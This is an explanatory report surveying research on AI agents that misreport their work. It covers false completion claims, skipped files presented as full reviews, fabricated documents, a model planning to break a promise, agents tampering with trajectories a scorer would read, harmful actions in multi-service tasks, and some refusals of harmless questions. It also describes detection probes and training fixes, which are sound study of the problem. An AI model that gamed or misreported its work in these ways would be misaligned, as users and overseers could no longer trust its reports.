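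Forgetting doesn't explain every unfinished job. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to Fortune. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to go through one by one. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Greenblatt saw similar behavior in Claude Opus 4.5, which often stopped just before filling its context window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop well short, at around 500,000 to 700,000. The models typically skipped the harder parts, where a failure would have been more obvious. That pattern made Greenblatt suspect their training.

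### How training can reward looking finished

After pretraining, developers train agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and it often can't check everything.

Consider a model that has failed at a task and can either admit it or claim success. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point and an honest failure earns h. The grader catches a false claim with probability q and then deducts c points. On average, the false claim scores higher whenever:

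(1 − q) − q × c > h

If an honest report of failure scores zero and false claims carry no penalty, a model that has failed will score higher on average by claiming success, unless the grader catches every false claim. Suppose an accepted claim scores 1 point. If the grader catches 90% of false claims, a false claim still averages 0.1 points. Awarding 0.2 points for an honest report of failure would reverse the incentive. The incentive to claim success falsely resembles the incentive to guess on a quiz. The model doesn't need to plan a deception, because training strengthens whatever wording tended to come before a high score.

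Smyth and colleagues suggest that the same habit could also arise without the model fooling a grader. If the training tasks are easy enough, the model does the work every time it says it has. Training then scores the claim and the work identically, so the model may learn to say it has finished rather than to finish. The fault would appear only later, when a job is long or tedious enough that the model claims to have finished without doing so. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right, or whether training caused the false reports they found.

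Cost-cutting may also contribute to the problem. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tended to prefer longer answers because they looked more thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then train models to be concise. If developers take this too far, Singhal said, models do less than the user asked without saying so.

Greenblatt calls the resulting behavior "apparent-success-seeking". In his experience, a report on unfinished work often contains a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with neat checkmarks, and barely mentions the gaps or leaves them out. He mostly used Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on very difficult, hard-to-check tasks, often with no person involved for long stretches. He expects fewer such problems in routine coding under close supervision. His account therefore helps identify the kind of job more prone to false reports, but it is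 a poor guide to how often an assistant will misreport a calendar change.

A controlled experiment supports part of this explanation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

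| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward than it had earlier. This dependence also grew in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report. Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style to check whether the model had simply become more responsive to any authority. Over the run, it sided more and more with the grader against users or company leaders. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and company leaders.

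The released o3 did have safety training, and it is now an old model. Breaking a promise also differs from making a false report, though in one published example the model did both: it used the forbidden tool and didn't tell the user. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on capable models can make honesty depend on the expected reward, which must be true for the explanation from training to hold.

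Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organization that tests advanced models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks and found agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. This fits the idea that a false claim becomes more attractive as the real work gets harder. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of those agents expected a scorer to read their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A trajectory is therefore good evidence only if the harness records it where the agent can't alter it.

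### What developers report about their own models

Developers now look for false reports in their own testing. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic, according to Smyth and colleagues.

Reports of coding work seem to have become much more honest on at least one of these tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the card for Claude Fable 5, that model's rate of dishonest summaries of code work was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Honesty in general has improved less steadily. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The model more often followed a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it)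 to assert claims it knew to be false.

A model may also behave better in a test than when it handles a user's email. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 scored high for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score meant that the awareness seemed to shape a real choice. The post criticizes the system card for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Low rates of false completion reports in an audit are still good news, but a buyer can't assume the rates will be as low in ordinary use.

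### Is the assistant mistaken, or does it have the evidence?

An assistant that overclaims has evidence against its claim in its own record, unlike one that is mistaken because a tool's answer misled it. Whether overclaiming amounts to lying depends on what happens inside the model, which can't be determined from the record.

Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It could therefore work out the truth from the information it had, but it may have noticed the gap only when the question made it recheck the record. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clearly intentional way, and he suspects that the false reports come from a mixture of learned habits and rationalization. The late version of o3 was sometimes more explicit. In one run that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, it wrote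 in its reasoning that it planned to make a promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception".

In most runs the agent makes no such admission, so Xu and colleagues tried to detect false reports from the numbers a model computes as it works. Their system, MCAIR, published in October 2026, also tries to get the agent to correct the report. They count a report as false if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as requested and the record of the run doesn't support that. An agent that admits failure, or openly says it used a different source, counts as faithful.

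They collected 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were solvable, and others were impossible as requested because the file reader was broken, the file was irrelevant or the document wasn't available to download. The agents made false reports in 940 runs.

At every step, a model converts its input into long lists of numbers called hidden states. MCAIR takes the hidden state from the first step, which reflects the original request, and the one from the step that produces the report. Between them it puts an average of the two or three steps before the report, with later steps counting more. It joins these into one list, z, and computes:

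risk = σ(w · z + b)

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from the labeled runs, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A risk above 0.5 raises an alarm. During a run, the current step replaces the report, so the alarm can go off before the agent has claimed anything.

Given a random run containing a false report and a random faithful one, MCAIR rates the false one as riskier 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The best language-model judge in the study, which read the report, the files and some or all of the trajectory, did so at most 84% of the time. But the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and a leading model of late 2026 might do considerably better.

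When the alarm goes off, the harness interrupts the agent and prompts it to check what it has obtained. The harness can do this up to three times during a run, and can then prompt the agent to revise its final report up to twice. Xu and colleagues tested these corrections on impossible tasks with three versions of the agent's instructions. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a false report.

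| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma with MCAIR | Qwen3-8B | Qwen with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| No added instruction | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Report limitations truthfully | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

MCAIR lowered the rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points across the six pairs, from about 57% to 16%. The plain instruction to be truthful, without any probe, cut Qwen's false reports by more than half, so the model must have been able to recognize many of its failures, even though it often didn't report them under its usual instructions.

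The results don't show that these models lie. A probe can find information in hidden states that the model doesn't use when it writes, and Xu and colleagues describe a false report as a mismatch with the record, not as proof of intent. Part of the probe's success may also come from recognizing an impossible task, which is easier than recognizing a false report about one, since 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful runs were successes on solvable tasks. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues removed the first step, where the agent has little more than the request to go on. The probe for Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on web-search tasks when its training data included none, though a small set of labeled examples brought it up to 84%.

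MCAIR also raises false alarms. In a collection where 29% of reports were false, roughly a quarter of its alarms were for faithful runs. That proportion would be higher for an assistant that makes false reports less often. The correction test used only impossible tasks, so it did not measure how often an alarm would lead an agent to withdraw a true report.

A correct warning from the probe may not stop an agent from making a false report. One agent couldn't get a specified document about the Human Genome Project, so it found a related one, saved it under the requested name and wrote a research note from it. The probe's risk score stayed above 0.89 through both final revisions, but the agent still told the user that it had successfully created the note. A harness could at least have used the score to warn the user. In another run, the agent had to find an ingredient in a presentation that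 contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", but the probe's risk score was only 0.0004.

Someone using Siri or Muse can't install a probe like this, because it needs access to the model's hidden states and has to be trained separately for each model. The assistant's developer would have to build it in.

### Training a model to admit failure

The scoring formula above suggests rewarding honest failure more and penalizing false claims more. OpenAI did both for Codex. It built practice environments where key files were missing or the code didn't match what the task assumed. Training penalized results inconsistent with the agent's actions and rewarded the agent for correctly acknowledging missing resources and other limits. On artificial test cases of this kind, the share in which the agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%. It matters that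 the obstacles are real, because rewarding any admission of failure could teach an agent to give up on work it can do.

The improvement may not extend to other kinds of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that work, on file reviews that were long but feasible. When those models left files unread, 93.6% of their reports either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Training an agent to report an obstacle, such as a missing file, may do little to make it admit that it skipped work. The comparison can't show whether the models would have been worse without the earlier training.

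OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the work. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), the model gives its answer and then, on request, writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The grader scores this confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the score for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut. OpenAI found that models often confessed to faults they had concealed in their answers, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest. The original answer can still contain a false claim, so the user benefits only if the software running the model asks for the confession and either acts on it or passes it on.

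Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make it less open about taking shortcuts. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

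The Codex penalty worked differently, because it depended on whether the result matched what the agent had done. Keeping quiet about a shortcut helps a model if the grader reads only its report, but much less if the grader also has a reliable record of its actions, so graders need to see the trajectory too.

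## How often assistants misreport their work

Researchers measure false reports by comparing an agent's account with separate evidence, such as a company's database, a log of tool calls or the hidden state of a simulated house. Their results range from 3% to nearly 100%, partly because some are percentages of failed runs and others are percentages of all runs or all reports. A user usually needs to know the chance that a report of "done" is false, which is different from these percentages.

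### The chance that "done" is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. After each conversation, a program compares the final state with the state the task called for, and the run succeeds only if they match. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

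The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by the wording of the agent's last message. Advani counted phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as signs of a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" as signs of an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. In a check of 200 runs from the first two groups, human labels matched this sorting 91.5% of the time.

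| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | Share of "done" reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | about 7% |

The last column is calculated from Advani's counts. The calculation treats all 8,146 successful runs as reports of success and leaves out the 361 ambiguous messages, which gives 616 / (616 + 8,146), or 7%. If every ambiguous message were also a false claim, the figure would be about 11%. The 7% would also be higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

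The same calculation works for any job. Suppose an assistant succeeds in a share s of its attempts and reports success in a share m of its failures. If it also reports success whenever it succeeds, then:

chance that "done" is false = (1 − s) × m / [(1 − s) × m + s]

| Success rate (s) | 5% of failures reported as success | 45% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 51% | 65% |
| 50% | 5% | 31% | 44% |
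| 80% | 1% | 10% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 2% | 4% |

The number of false reports depends on how often an assistant fails as well as how often it admits failure. Even a fairly honest assistant will produce a noticeable number of them on a job it usually gets wrong, and one that rarely admits failure can still be fairly safe to believe on a job it almost always gets right.

Telecom had only 15 false successes. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent had access to it. Advani suggests that a second party who can check the state may discourage false reports, but treats this as a hypothesis because only the telecom tasks worked this way and they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

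The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons in writing before it answers, but when it falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

A run can fail even when the agent did part of the task correctly. If an agent cancels the right order but sends the refund to the wrong card, the final state is wrong, and "your refund has been processed" counts as a false success. The 7% is therefore best read as the chance that something is wrong when the agent ends with a confident message.

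Advani also studied AppWorld, a test with simulated apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. It resembles a personal assistant's work more closely, but the available runs used old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. Among failed runs in which the agent recorded a final status, 75.8% recorded "success". Advani's counts imply that about 71% of those agents' "success" statuses were false. Agents that failed were more likely to falsely report success on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%), a pattern that may have lasted better than the overall rates. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 tool calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

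### Reviews that skip files

The claim "I went through everything" covers every item in a collection, so it is false if the agent skipped even one, whereas "Your refund has been processed" covers only one transaction.

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, which tests claims of this second kind. They gave 12 models five jobs: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing a company's infrastructure settings (100), deciding whether a payments service was ready for release (221), checking mathematical proofs (240) and planning a software team's work from its backlog (519). For each job, the model had to write a one-page brief and explain what its review had covered. All the jobs were feasible, with no broken tools or missing files. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

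A file counted as "touched" if the agent's tool results included at least one line found in no other file, so a search that happened to return such a line was enough. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

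| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading, share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
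| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |

The other four models were open-weight, and 65% to 85% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The models differed more in how they misled than in how often. Opus 5 always included some claim about its coverage, true or false, while Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had skipped.

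In one run, Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra's report on a release check was misleading in a subtler way. It accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had touched only 136 of them. An incomplete review can be useful, as in another run where Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it hadn't read.

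The formula also applies here if silence about coverage counts as presenting a review as complete. With s at 32.1% and m at 80.4%, about 63% of the reviews presented as complete were incomplete. The true share was higher, because agents could touch a file without reading all of it, and they read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs.

Agents that skipped material missed serious defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four in each collection, such as a nightly backup that reported success although it had been failing for weeks. Agents mentioned a defect in their reports 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to spot it appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines were missing. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed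 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check. Many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

In the controlled comparison, 31% of the reviews presented as complete were incomplete when the agent had to use helper agents, compared with 52% when it couldn't use them. Helpers reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

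All these rates come from deliberately demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior, so they made the collections larger and scattered the evidence for the defects. They refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. A Claude model judged whether each incomplete report was misleading. When it judged each one eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the reports.

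Smyth and colleagues didn't test email, so applying their results to an inbox is an inference. The closest match is the backlog job, which involved hundreds of short documents. Any of them could contain something urgent, and the user would see only a one-page brief. A request to go through six months of email for unpaid bills is similar. A summary of 30 messages that arrived overnight is far smaller than any of the five jobs, so an agent has less reason to skip part of it. Email could also be harder than those jobs, since a mail search may return only the first lines of each message or the first page of results. The 63% isn't an estimate for either request, but an unsupported "I checked everything" is a more realistic worry with the six-month search than with the overnight summary.

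### False claims in everyday coding sessions

Made-up tasks can make misreporting look more or less common than it is in ordinary work. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore examined real sessions between software developers and coding agents. They sampled 435 reports, at most one per session, and compared the claims in each with the record of the work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

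A typical report contained about six checkable claims, and figures elsewhere in the paper imply that roughly one in five was unfaithful. Some of the unfaithful claims concerned details or technical explanations rather than whether the job was done, so the 37% figure doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs were unfinished.

Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. Often the agent had done real work but claimed to have achieved more than it had. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, then told the user that the plugin should now start normally. It hung when the user next tried to start it. Another agent added four files to a list of six, and the files did exist, but it reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

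Fixing such a problem took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures cover only the errors that users noticed, so they don't measure the effects of errors that users missed.

The developers had chosen to publish their logs and worked on public projects, so they may not be typical even of programmers. But nobody had sabotaged a tool or chosen a task to provoke a false report, so the study is good evidence that misreporting occurs in ordinary use, at least in coding.

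### When a tool is broken or a file is missing

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied how agents behave when they can't do a task as requested. They wrote 200 tasks in five groups, each task with an obstacle, such as a disabled file-reading tool, a file that didn't contain the answer, or a request for a document that didn't exist. An agent could always be honest by describing the obstacle or saying where its answer came from.

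Across 11 models, agents hid the problem in an average of 62.5% of tasks with a broken file reader and 76.4% of tasks with an irrelevant file. When the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was available, they used that one without saying so 53.6% of the time. When the document didn't exist, they wrote one and presented it as genuine in 45% of cases. One agent, asked for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, recorded "Dose found: None" but then gave a specific dose.

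Because success was impossible, these percentages measure m in the formula, not the chance that an ordinary "done" is false. The models are also old now. GPT-5 already showed that progress can be uneven. It never hid that a document didn't exist, but it hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks.

How often the assistants concealed a problem depended heavily on the wording of the request. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room for "I couldn't open the file." In tests on three models, removing this requirement reduced concealment by 22 to 40 percentage points. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report problems reduced it from 64–83%, depending on the model, to 25–50%.

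*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) adds a likely reason for differences between systems. After a tool failed, agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the harness instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool returned a clear error. Agents reported clear errors honestly, but often carried on when they had to infer the failure from an odd or empty result. None of the nine sets of harness instructions the study audited covered that situation. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest responses to roughly a tenth.

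### Reaching a goal without reporting it correctly

An agent can also finish a job without realizing it, which most tests would record as an ordinary failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored finishing a task separately from recognizing that it was finished. It tested embodied agents, which see and move through a space, on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The agent had to do things such as find an object or switch on a lamp, and then report the outcome. It saw only the view from a camera at its position and got no signal about whether an action had worked.

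Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state in almost the same share of tasks, 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao both reached that state and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. After reaching the goal, InternVL often kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

Other models were too quick to report. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a false report in 24.6% of tasks, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and the older Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. Of all the reports each model made, about 30% of Gemini's were false, compared with 69% of GPT-5.4's and 77% of Claude's. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal.

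Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. This raised Gemini's rate of correctly reported successes by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. The feedback stopped many of Claude's premature claims but did not help it finish many more tasks.

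The study deliberately withheld confirmation, so its rates shouldn't be applied to an assistant that can check whether a smart lamp is on. They may be more relevant to an assistant that operates a program by looking at the screen and has to judge from an image whether a click had any effect.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues used only impossible tasks, Smyth and colleagues used long, tedious ones, and Yang and colleagues used whatever developers were working on. The studies also set different standards for a false report. Yang and colleagues counted a claim as a false report if it merely went beyond the evidence, whereas Smyth and colleagues accepted one line as proof that an agent had touched a file.

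The same model can look honest in one test and unreliable in another. Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code work only 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's testing, yet 75% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. A model may be good at disclosing a failed test that appears in its record but miss that it never opened 59 files, because skipping a file produces no error message. This explanation would also fit the results on tool failures, where agents were honest about errors they could see.

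This suggests that a personal assistant is less likely to falsely report success after a booking is rejected with a clear error than after an incomplete mailbox search. This is still a prediction, because none of these studies tested Siri AI, Alexa+, Muse or dots, which have their own tools and instructions.

The newest models with measured rates here are the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families and others from around the same time, and their successors may do better. The developers' published results are mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims, and that it confidently stated answers it was unsure of in "a surprising number of cases". OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show that it describes its own work more accurately,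 such as how much of a folder it has read.

More capable assistants should make fewer false reports even if they are no more candid, because they have fewer failures to misreport. Smyth and colleagues found no sign in their experiment with helpers that the more capable Claude and GPT models were more open about incomplete reviews. But if an assistant keeps reporting 45% of its failures as successes while its success rate rises from 80% to 95%, the share of its success reports that are false falls from about 10% to about 2%.

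## Choosing email, calendar and account jobs to hand over

A user can avoid many false reports by handing over only the jobs that assistants usually finish. In tests, agents completed some email and calendar jobs nearly every time and others almost never. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, and a rate based on single tries doesn't show how reliably an agent would do the same job every day.

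### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use three measures of success. pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in one try, pass@k is the share it completes at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k. If a task has the same chance p of success on every try, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p at 80% and three tries, pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 51%.

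Nobody can observe p directly, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, calculate how often k runs picked at random from those n would include at least one success, or consist only of successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100% because any four of those runs include a success, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

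pass@k is the relevant measure when the user can recognize a good result and a bad one costs nothing, as when an assistant drafts three versions of an invitation. pass^k matters for a job that runs again and again with nobody watching. An assistant with a 95% chance of getting each morning's summary right has a 77% chance of getting through five days without a mistake, and only a 21% chance of getting through thirty.

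The chances of success for the steps within a job also multiply, as they did for the eight calls in the dentist request. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success, the whole job has about a 90% chance.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

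Forty steps is realistic. In *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 41 tool calls per job in real calendar, email, reminder and notes apps. But the table overstates the risk from errors that an agent can see and correct. If a calendar rejects a badly formatted date, the agent can try again. The table is more accurate for errors that produce no message, such as a valid date in the wrong week.

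Even the newest models sometimes get easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They kept only questions that at least one of the models they used while writing the test got wrong. At least three of four people also had to answer each group's starting question correctly. Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools.

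| Model | Right in one try | Right in all four tries at a question | Right in all 16 tries at a group of four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a question made almost no difference to GPT-6.2 Astra, because it tended to get the same questions wrong each time. Most of its fall to 92.4% came from having to get four different questions right. Claude Opus 5.5 fell much further, and about four points of that fall came from refusing some harmless questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, which trying again wouldn't fix.

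Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that an assistant is more likely to make a mistake when it takes times from a photographed timetable than from an email. Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with images. It can still make a large difference overall, since GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the strictest measure dropped from 92.4% to 74.3% at a low effort setting.

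Because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong, these rates overstate how often a model would misread an ordinary email. People working without tools also missed about 9% of the starting questions. But each question resembles one step of a longer job, and the results show how quickly a small error rate grows when every step has to be right.

### Some jobs keep working and others keep failing

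*Claw-Anything* (2026) describes a much harder test for agents with access to most of a user's digital life. A language model invented people and simulated months of activity for each of them, adding emails, calendar events, notes, payments and app logs round by round. One is a senior engineer on a Saudi construction project who works six weeks on and two weeks off. The simulation also added clutter, such as discarded drafts and cancelled to-dos. Each of the test's 200 tasks involves, on average, about ten services and 190,000 words of records.

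GPT-5.5 did best, completing 34.5% of the tasks in a single try. It completed 53.5% at least once in three tries and 20.0% in all three. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 31.8%, 48.0% and 13.5%.

If every task had given Opus 4.7 the same 31.8% chance, its pass@3 would have been about 68% and its pass^3 about 3%. The actual results were much more divided. The published percentages are enough to work out how many of the 200 tasks it completed never, once, twice or every time:

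| Successes in three tries | Expected if all tasks were equally hard | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 104 |
| 1 | 89 | 28 |
| 2 | 41 | 41 |
| 3 | 6 | 27 |

The model failed every time on more than half the tasks, and it succeeded every time on four times as many tasks as would be expected if all were equally hard. Success therefore depends heavily on the kind of job, and 32% is a poor estimate of the success rate for most individual jobs.

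These counts also show how well one try predicts the next. When Opus 4.7 succeeded on one try at a task, it succeeded on another try about 64% of the time. After one failure, the next try succeeded about 17% of the time, and after two failures, about 8%. With jobs like these, someone whose assistant has failed twice is better off changing the request or doing the job by hand than trying a third time. One success is encouraging but not enough to justify leaving a job unattended. The real success rates could also be lower, because every try started from the same records, while the inbox changes between runs of a weekly job.

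In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide with smaller jobs. They built working copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, wrote 44 tasks for them, and had agents attempt each task five times. A program compared the databases before and after each run, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming success. In its best setup on OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 22 of the tasks at least 60% of the time, passed six others less often, and never passed the remaining 16.

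### One service or several

Averaged over all models and setups, the success rate of Li and colleagues' agents was 23 percentage points higher on tasks within one service than on tasks that combined two or three. In one task that no agent completed, the agent had to rearrange an on-call rota by reading the schedule in a document, checking the calendar for people on leave, finding agreed swaps in Slack, and posting the new rota there. Li and colleagues caution that their multi-service tasks may also have been more complex in other ways. However, scores in *Claw-Anything* also fell as the number of services rose.

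Tasks that combined services were also riskier. In 24 of Li and colleagues' tasks, the agent could do harm, for example by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. Agents with full instructions did something harmful in 7% to 33% of runs on these tasks, depending on the model and harness. Across all setups, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower when a task involved only one service. On OpenClaw, the most successful model, Opus 4.6, completed 63% of the ordinary tasks but took a harmful action in 23% of runs on the risky ones. GPT-5.4 completed 53% of the ordinary tasks and took a harmful action in 7% of the risky runs, partly because it sometimes refused to act at all.

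A user can often break a job that spans several services into parts. Instead of telling the assistant "Sort out my trip to Leeds," she could ask it to find the train booking in her email and tell her the times. After checking them against the booking, she can ask it to add them to her calendar. This gives her a chance to catch a wrong time before it reaches her calendar, though Li and colleagues didn't test the approach. It also takes more of her attention, which may cancel out the effort saved on a small job.

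An assistant needs access to every service its job requires, and ideally to little else. Disconnecting services isn't a general remedy, because the assistant can't use information it can't reach. *Claw-Anything* reports that removing the tools for tasks that depended on several services cut the success rate from 24% to zero, and that removing the activity history from tasks that depended on it cut the rate from 21% to zero.

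How an assistant connects to a service also matters. Opus 4.7 completed 40.0% of the 150 *Claw-Anything* tasks that needed only text commands, but 7.3% of the 50 that also required operating a simulated phone through its screen. GPT-5.5 completed 40.2% of the first group and 17.3% of the second. If an assistant can connect directly to a calendar, that is probably a better choice than having it tap through the app.

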